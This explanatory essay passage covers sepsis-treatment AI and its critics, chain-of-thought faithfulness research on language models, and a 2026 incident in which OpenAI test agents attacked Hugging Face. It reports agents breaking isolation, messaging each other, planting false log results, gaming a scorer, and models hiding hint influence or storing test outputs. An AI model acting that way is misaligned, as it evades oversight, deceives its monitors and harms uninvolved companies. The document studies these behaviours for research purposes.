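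Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy of their own, and it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the policy favoured an option doctors had almost never tried. The AI Clinician's rule against rare treatments is a sensible protection against this particular mistake.

They also examined the plot that the developers of both sepsis programs had offered as support. In it, mortality is lowest where the doctors' dose matched the program's and rises on either side. They drew the same plot for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both produced the same U shape, and for vasopressors the three plots were indistinguishable. This happens because most recommended doses are small compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so a big gap between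 the recommended and actual dose usually just means that the patient received a lot of the drug, and the sickest patients receive the most.

Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, were among Gottesman's co-authors. The paper appeared in May 2018, months before the AI Clinician was published with a plot of this kind as part of its validation.

### The critics and the reply

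Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, began by pointing out an odd published result, that a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They tried to reproduce the program with 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors, using one-hour blocks instead of four-hour ones. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment for hours while her blood pressure was below the usual target.

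A month later, the developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), pointed out in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that Jeter's team had tested a different model on a different group of patients, and that one patient proves little. The reply is convincing on the last point, because the patient's doctors had themselves allowed very low blood pressure for more than 10 hours, which suggests an unusual case.

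It is less convincing about the no-drug policy. The developers correctly explained that importance sampling judges this policy only by the healthiest patients. They argued that their own policy could not have benefited in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor. But patients whose treatment happened to match its advice could still have been healthier in some other respect. Jeter's team also overstated its case when it suggested that the program had learned to avoid difficult patients because of the weights. The program learned from the table of moves between states, and the researchers used the weights only to compare finished policies.

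Jeter and colleagues had a stronger objection to the four-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover within one block after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The block's summary may then show normal pressure alongside the drug, and the program could learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. The developers conceded that four hours was coarse. They rejected another criticism, that the program should have earned rewards for restoring blood pressure. Past trials had found that treatments can improve such short-term measures but worsen survival, so the developers preferred to reward survival.

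To show that their model of patients was realistic, the developers simulated 2.5 million courses of illness. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, close to the real rate of 22.5%. But the simulated patients received the treatments doctors usually chose, so the match is only weak evidence of how accurate the model would be under a policy that treats patients differently. The developers also reported that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. That leaves 237 states, nearly a third, in which doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

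The two teams came closest to agreement on explanation. The 2018 paper had called the program's decisions "clinically interpretable" because a separate model showed that they depended mainly on sensible variables. Jeter's team objected that a ranking of variables across all patients does not explain any single dose. The developers agreed that their method did not explain decisions for individual patients. They also wrote that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients directly and needed prospective testing, on new patients as doctors treat them.

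### When to start vasopressin

Later researchers reduced some of these problems by asking a narrower question. Doctors usually first give patients in septic shock the vasopressor norepinephrine, and may then add a second, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a program to decide each hour whether to start the second drug. Their reward combined survival with short-term measures such as blood pressure and a score for organ failure. They trained the program on the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on those of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

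The program would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started the drug earlier, while patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. When doctors' decisions agreed with the program's, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%). For a patient with a 40% risk of dying, this would mean a risk of about 35%.

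The result depended on choices the researchers could reasonably have made differently. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour blocks, gave each part of the reward equal importance, or lowered the discount from 0.99 to 0.95. They also calculated that a hidden confounder could explain the whole effect if it changed both the chance of following the program and the chance of dying by a little under 50%. Their data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly matter that much.

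According to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the study, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials are a reason not to expect a large benefit from this timing rule, although they didn't test it. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that she does not think the study shows that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

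Such a trial would show how the advice performs on the patients who matter. Chance would decide whose doctors saw the advice, so hidden differences between the groups would tend to even out. In 2018 the AI Clinician's developers were planning to try it in British hospitals, according to *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, and in 2023 they described a prospective evaluation as ongoing. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the vasopressin team also plans to use its model in hospitals. The evidence for the claimed benefits of both programs still comes from past records.

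Programs that warn of sepsis have progressed further, partly because doctors can later establish whether a patient had it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a prospective study of one such system, TREWS, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. This comparison was not randomised either, and clinicians may respond faster to some kinds of patients. When outsiders tested a widely used rival from the company Epic, it caught only 33% of cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right.

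### Whether an explanation changes the prescription

If doctors can't check a dose directly, an explanation might still help them decide when to follow the advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations change what doctors prescribe. The team, which included several of the AI Clinician's developers, recruited 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor saw 16 patient cases on a computer, four of them for practice, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour.

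Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. In one, they saw only the patient's data. In the others, they also saw the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare prescriptions. The average differences from the data-only condition were:

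| Added information | Fluid (mL per hour) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice had a statistically significant effect on the doses doctors chose for both drugs, with or without the explanation, while the other doctors' doses did not. The explanation had no measurable additional effect. Its average rating was about 2 out of 5, and doctors who rated it as useful were no more likely to follow the advice. Asking doctors whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor way to find out how it affects their decisions.

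The explanation was weak. It listed the five measurements in which the patient most resembled a typical member of her state. This explains why the program put her in that state, but not why patients in that state should get the recommended dose. Some doctors commented that the listed variables made little physiological sense. The researchers acknowledge that a better explanation might have had more influence.

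More influence would not necessarily have been better. Nobody knew the right dose for these patients, so the study could measure only how much the doctors changed their doses, not whether the changes were right. An ideal explanation would make doctors follow good advice and reject bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately bad recommendations. In another study they cite, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

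### Reliability or readability

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether doctors should use advice that nobody can explain. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that proven accuracy can be enough to justify using such advice. Like Zittrain, he points out that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors have also used treatments for years because they seemed sensible in theory, until trials showed they were useless or harmful. London concludes that careful testing for a specific purpose is a better safeguard than a plausible account of how something works.

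Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reached a similar view in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They think people can be justified in believing a program's output if the process that produced it is reliable, and that evidence of reliability can come from testing, a history of successful use and expert knowledge. They add that this justifies believing the output, but not necessarily acting on it. A doctor who has good reason to think a drug would prolong a patient's life must still consider whether the patient wants it.

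Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. The decision tree copied from a Pong network is an example. She would instead use a readable model from the start, which she thinks often sacrifices little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful measurements, as hospital records mostly do. Someone who can follow the model's reasoning can notice when it relies on a mistyped value or lacks an important fact.

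The AI Clinician is a difficult case for both London and Rudin. It does not meet London's standard, because nobody has shown that its advice is reliable. Its table is fairly close to what Rudin wants, but the most serious doubts concern the evidence behind the table, and a clearer layout would not remove them.

Readability is still useful while the evidence is this weak. Gottesman and colleagues could see that withholding treatment from the sickest patients made no clinical sense, although a program had calculated that it was best. They recommend having clinicians inspect a policy because the statistics can't settle whether it works. Inspection can expose an absurd recommendation, but London's trials are needed to confirm a surprising one that happens to be right, such as giving vasopressors to many more patients. If a trial showed a clear benefit, refusing the advice because it came from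 a network would be hard to defend to the patients who would die as a result. Without a trial, a hospital that followed the advice would be experimenting on its patients, who would bear the risk whether or not the policy was readable.

### What an affected person can demand in the EU

Patients are less able than doctors to judge such advice. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine makes certain important decisions about them. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this means in case C-203/22, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The case did not involve medicine or reinforcement learning.

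According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) summarises the ruling as requiring the company to describe the procedure and principles it applied, so that the person can tell which of her data it used. A complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company could instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes that the information contains a trade secret, it must inform a court or data protection authority, which then weighs both sides' interests.

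It is much easier to say how an opaque network's result would change with different data than to explain fully how the network works, because someone can change the input and run the network again. In the credit case, the customer might learn that a higher income would have got her the contract. Similarly, a sepsis patient could learn that the program would have recommended less vasopressor if her blood pressure had been higher, but she would still not know whether the dose was right for her.

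This right mainly covers decisions that a machine makes alone. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that an earlier ruling extended it to a score that someone else "draws strongly" on when deciding about a contract. Dosing advice that doctors nearly always followed might count too, but both rulings concern credit scores and don't settle that question.

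Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to ask whoever used an AI system for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even when a person made the final decision. The right covers decisions that rely on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

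Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and since the right depends on that category, people will probably not be able to rely on it before then. It may never help a sepsis patient, because a program that recommends drug doses would normally count as high-risk as a medical device, and medical devices fall under a different annex that Article 86 does not mention. The patient would have to rely on data protection law and on her doctors' ordinary duty to tell her about her treatment.

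## Language models that write out their reasoning

Doctors saw a list of five measurements beside the AI Clinician's doses as an explanation. A language model can give what looks like a far better explanation by writing out a page of reasoning in ordinary sentences before its answer. This text is called its *chain of thought*. For example, if a model is asked what a coat cost before a 20% discount reduced its price to £40, it may write that £40 is 80% of the original price, divide 40 by 0.8, and answer £50.

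The working is a good argument for £50, and anyone can check it. But as in the crate game, it may be a poor explanation of how the network produced its answer. The network might have computed 50 as soon as it processed the question, and written the division only because worked answers usually contain one. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the output, so a chain of thought can be unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true.

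### Sixteen attempts at one question

A language model first learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning can then treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one way to do this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To make a model called R1-Zero, the company trained an existing model with 671 billion weights on questions with known answers, without first showing it any worked solutions.

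For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. A simple program compared each final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. For programming problems, it ran the code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, only required the model to put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

The training method then scored each attempt against the other 15:

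score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, leaving aside the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A refined version of the policy-gradient update then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

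All the tokens in an attempt share its score. If a correct attempt contains two mistakes that cancel out, or half a page that is irrelevant to the answer, those tokens also score 1.73, like the robot's wasted step in the corridor. DeepSeek had no equivalent of Lean for ordinary prose, and it left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because they are hard to verify.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 questions of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its attempts also grew much longer and came to include checks, fresh starts and alternative approaches. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in them.

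Nobody had asked for these habits, but they built on what the original model had already learned. Its training data included a great deal of mathematical text and computer code, and DeepSeek found that some of the web pages in it contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The researchers think this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

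### Making the text readable

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. This is unsurprising, because mixing languages did not lower the reward as long as the answer was right.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company changed the text in several ways. It collected attempts by R1-Zero that had right answers and a readable format. People rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, and a language model rewrote many more, which people then checked. R1 learned from a few thousand of these examples before reinforcement learning, during which it received an extra reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a later round of supervised training, the developers discarded examples with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

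The language reward slightly reduced the model's performance. An early version trained on the rewritten examples scored 59.0% on the AIME, which the developers attribute to the small number of examples, but the finished R1 reached 79.8%. In this case, making the text readable lowered performance slightly, and most of the loss was temporary.

R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid pronouns. R1's developers say they had it write "I" more often because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. They warn that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and say that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects their own engineering. A reader who finds R1's reasoning more convincing than R1-Zero's is partly responding to that editing. The style doesn't show which text is closer to what the network computes.

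### Small changes throughout the network

Since the written reasoning may mislead, an investigator might compare a model's weights before and after reinforcement learning to find out what the training added. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for a range of published models and found that between 68.5% and 96% of each model's weights had stayed the same. The figure for R1-Zero was 86%. Supervised training left only 6–15% unchanged.

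The changed weights are still hard to study, because 14% of 671 billion is about 94 billion, more than 800 times as many weights as Leela's whole network contains. They are also scattered through nearly every part of the model. Mukherjee and colleagues could reproduce almost the same model by allowing only those weights to change, which confirms that they carry the effect of the training but does not show what they do.

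The weight changes may be sparse because the model learns from its own attempts, rather than because of the reward. In experiments, supervised training on a model's own correct answers also left most weights unchanged, while training on unfamiliar text with a method that learns from preferences between answers changed more than 90% of them. A model already assigns high probability to its own attempts, so learning from them requires only small adjustments.

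Rounding hides many of those adjustments. Large models usually store each weight with few digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), an update must be about 1/256 of a weight's size before the stored number changes. A weight of 0.5 has to shift by about 0.002, and most updates in this kind of training are smaller. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) adds that the update can affect nearly every weight in the more precise copy that the training program keeps, while the rounded copy looks almost unchanged.

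*The Path Not Taken* (2025) criticises Mukherjee's team for using one fixed tolerance to decide whether a weight had changed, since the rounding depends on the weight's size. Using a better test, it reports that 36–92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6–18.8% after supervised training. The contrast remains, although the range is wide. The model computes its answers with the rounded weights, so the unchanged ones play no part in the difference training makes. But "small subnetwork" suggests a separate component that could be taken out and studied, and nobody has found one.

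### Planting a hint

Researchers can test the written reasoning more directly by adding an influence of their own and checking whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question without a hint, then ask it again with one, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model answers B the first time and D the second, the hint presumably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. The faithfulness rate is the share of such changed answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

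*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the best-known earlier results, from Chen and colleagues (2025). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Training with an outcome reward raised such rates only modestly before they levelled off. In another of the team's experiments, a model used hints more and more as it learned to exploit them for reward, but it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

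Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The text hints changed the answer to the suggested one in about a third of the runs, or 10,276 times, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and size was a poor guide to which would do well. The type of hint mattered a great deal:

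| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data label this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

The two lowest rates are for the hints most like ordinary conversation, in which people often mention an expert's view or refer to what the model wrote earlier. Someone who asks about a contract or a symptom bears the consequences if the advice is wrong. That person can check whether the argument makes sense, but may not notice that the model based its answer on an opinion in the question.

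DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new criterion for an acknowledgement was broader. The criterion clearly affects the scores. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and also tried a second method that began by accepting any text with certain key phrases. For the professor's opinion, the first method gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. A text that mentions the professor, promises to check independently and then arrives at D would pass the second test but perhaps fail the first. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked seventh by the first method and first by the second.

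The test can also wrongly count text as unfaithful. A model may change its answer because the extra sentence disturbed it in some way unrelated to the suggestion. If its first answer was right, it has three wrong ones to switch to, so it would pick the suggested one by chance about a third of the time. Its text would then look unfaithful for not mentioning the suggestion, even though the suggestion hadn't influenced the answer.

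*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might lead the model to examine option D first and find an argument that determines its answer. The text would leave out what started the reasoning but correctly report the rest. This is a fair defence of some omissions, but the text would still mislead a reader who wants to know whether the professor's opinion mattered.

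Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer shown to a user. A rough keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. That conclusion seems too strong, because the instructions asked for one answer and there is little reason to discuss the prompt in a short reply. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually learn nothing about the hint.

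### Whether the answer depends on the text

The hint test can detect only influences that researchers thought to plant. A more general approach is to damage the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), researchers cut the text short, inserted mistakes, or replaced it with a row of full stops. The full stops did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of written reasoning did not come simply from having more tokens.

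Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used a refined version of this idea to follow models through training. Their first metric, *causal importance*, measures whether the answer depends on the text. They cut the chain of thought after each token, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability of the answer it had given after the full chain. They then averaged the gap between this probability and its final value over all the cuts.

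Suppose two models both end up giving their answer with a probability of 0.95, and the researchers cut each text at five points:

| Share of text kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The first model's answer was practically settled before it wrote most of its reasoning, so the reasoning's causal importance is almost 0. The second model needed nearly all of the text to reach its answer. Its average on the team's distance measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is about 0.50 if calculated with base-2 logarithms.

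Their second measure, *sufficiency*, is whether a reader could reach the answer from the text. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and give the rest to another language model, once with the question and once without. The text scores 1 if that model gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise. For the coat, "£40 is 80% of the old price, so divide 40 by 0.8" would be enough without the question, but "Reverse the discount to find the original price" would not. The measure is lenient, because a text can score 1 with some steps missing.

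A text can help a reader check an answer without explaining how the model reached it. If the first model's text contains a complete and correct calculation, a reader can use it to confirm the answer, even though the model did not rely on that calculation.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, separately on 40 types of puzzle, with a reward that depended on the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 types and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 types, meaning that cutting the reasoning short hardly affected the answer. The model's reasoning tended to stay useful on puzzles where it was useful at the start, and rarely became useful on the others.

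In one task, the model had to rotate, mirror and crop a table of numbers. Its answers improved while its text shrank to a general plan with no intermediate tables. But in geometry problems, the same model wrote out more of its calculations, and both measures rose. The most extreme case was another small model, Llama 3.2-3B, on a number puzzle called futoshiki. At the end of training, the model's entire chain of thought was "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

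The researchers suspected that the models could solve many of these puzzles without written reasoning, so they retrained them to answer directly. In tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were about 5 percentage points less accurate on average than those trained to answer directly. In tasks where at least one measure ended high, they were 18 points more accurate. The written reasoning therefore seems to have been largely unnecessary in the first group of tasks and useful in the second, and accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

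An outcome reward can still improve the written reasoning when the task requires it. Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably in tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 points. On difficult competition problems from the MATH collection, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%.

### How little it took to repair

Yu and colleagues then chose eight tasks in which both measures had ended near 0. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a few solutions written by o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, which they had asked to explain each step as if to a student. The training covered only the reasoning and not the final answers. The approximate scores at the end were:

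| Worked solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without the solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The rise in causal importance matters most here, because it shows that the model came to depend on the text it wrote. It could have learned to write like a teacher without using that text.

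Adding a reward for either measure also helped, even without worked solutions. Rewarding one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model rewarded for sufficiency could copy the question into its reasoning, so that the reader no longer needs to see the original question. The researchers therefore also scored the text after removing restatements of the question, and the improvement remained. The added rewards did not reliably help with tasks the model could hardly do, because the rewards contain no information about how to solve them.

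These experiments used models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, mostly on artificial puzzles, and limited the reasoning to 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 has about 100 times as many weights as the largest of them, and R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens. The effect of model size is also unclear. The smallest model ended with low scores on most tasks, while sufficiency generally rose in the largest, although some of its causal importance scores were near 0. The study shows that an outcome reward can produce decorative reasoning, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

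### When the model needs the text

Some researchers think critics have drawn too broad a conclusion from tests like these. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Emmons and colleagues, and Sydney Von Arx of the AI evaluation organisation METR, for the view that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs that text to perform well. Without writing anything down, a model can easily use a hint that gives away the answer, but it can't easily do a long calculation.

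The usual reason for expecting this is that each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the network can carry out in sequence before it writes something. For a longer calculation, it has to build on results it has already written. If the network is multiplying two long numbers and someone changes an intermediate result in the text, the final answer should change too.

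Yu's results fit this view well. The reasoning text mattered in tasks where the model did worse when answering directly, and on the difficult MATH problems it came to matter more as accuracy rose. The 2023 study also found less faithful reasoning on easier versions of its addition problems. A developer can run a rough test by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning. If the model does just as well, its reasoning text is weak evidence of how it reached the answer. If it does much worse, the text probably contains at least some of the real computation.

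A model may need the calculation it writes down and still leave out why it chose one method over another. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. Most faithfulness tests assess a whole text or a whole model, so they cannot identify which sentences mattered. People also can't always read the text a model needs, as R1-Zero's mixture of languages illustrates.

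### Training for faithful text

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to make the model rely more on its written reasoning to reach an answer. A model can normally read both the question and its reasoning while it writes the answer, so a hint in the question can affect the answer directly. One of their methods blocks the direct connection from question to answer while the program calculates each update. Another leaves the calculation unchanged but prevents the update from strengthening that connection. The rewards stay the same, and the model can still read the question when it writes its attempts.

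Jia and colleagues tested these methods on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time, and on faulty computer code that the model had to repair. In the second task, a model can cheat by storing the expected test outputs instead of fixing the fault, while its text describes an honest repair. They report that their methods made such shortcuts more visible in the reasoning. In some settings, the models also became less likely to follow a wrong hint. The trained models had between 1 and 12 billion weights, so the results have the same main limitation as Yu's.

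Their work also shows that a measure of success can mislead. When a hint changed the model's answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, while a 14-billion-weight model derived from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. Yet one of their measures wrongly ranked the DeepSeek-derived model higher. That measure, which is closely related to causal importance, compares a model's answer probabilities with and without access to its reasoning.

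The two measures may disagree because a model can accurately report a decision that it made without using its written reasoning. If a model chooses D as soon as it reads the professor's opinion, and then writes that it is following the professor, it would pass the hint test, but its written reasoning would have a causal importance near 0. A comparison of two models is too small to settle which measure is better, but it does mean that developers who reward one kind of faithfulness should test for the other.

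The reasoning text of commercial models may not become easier to monitor as the models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model's reasoning text is less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

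## The Hugging Face break-in and the search for the agents' reasons

In July 2026, investigators had to rely on language models' written reasoning to work out why the models had attacked a company. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, each working on a task by running commands and reading the results. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

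Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

The investigators later established in detail what the agents did. They had weaker evidence for why the agents did it, because that evidence came mostly from what the agents wrote. They had even weaker evidence for what in the training or the network had caused the behaviour.

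### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI and an outside team published separate reports on 26 August. The outside team's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. The three took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details from their report.

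The outside team had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. It could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had cut off all access to that model after the incident, even for its own researchers. The rest of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

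OpenAI had access to more of the history. For its technical report, it reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of attempts, including some from the models' training. Neither team describes studying the models' activations, so neither account includes anything like the interventions on the Sokoban network.

OpenAI first gave the outside team about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A check showed that they contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. After the team pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied a larger set chosen by a simpler search. The team then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its sender. It found the exact action behind 93 and a likely sender for another six, so the final record is close to complete for the days it covers.

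The agents had also altered some of that record. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts with false results that agents had planted. In one, a command that should have displayed "REAL" displayed "SPOOFTEST" instead. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler tampering. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements conflict unless OpenAI was referring to different logs, and neither report makes clear whether it was.

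### The reasons the agents wrote down

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they wrote that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained a flag in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed, but they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected. Someone who knew only how OpenAI scored the test could not have explained the break-in, because the agents did not need to break in to get a perfect score.

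Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", rather than by stealing answers. To reach this conclusion, they had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label all the reasons each one gave:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
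| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two labels. When GPT-5.6 Sol chose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. The team warns that these two reasons were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might study another attempt to learn how the scorer works. The team did not have time to check the labels carefully.

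The sample also came from a single hour, when the attack was already succeeding, and the agents that started the attack may have had different reasons. Agents had begun looking for a way into Hugging Face two days earlier, after one noticed a restricted dataset there containing another model's attempts at a similar test.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a questionable judge too, because copies of it had taken part in the attack. The team found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. The team noticed no outright lies but was not confident that it would have caught them.

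OpenAI says instead that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had reported much the same explanation in July. The agents' actions fit either account, because they downloaded private test data that could have helped with both aims. The outside team's account has better support because it rests on a rough count of motives, while OpenAI does not publish one. Many of the agents had also concluded that their tasks were impossible, which gave them little reason to look for a solution.

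Both accounts depend on how faithful the written reasoning is. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and the outside team found no evidence that the agents had manipulated their reasoning text to fool the scorer. This makes deliberate concealment less likely, but the experiments with planted hints showed that a model can leave out something that influenced its answer without any sign of hiding it.

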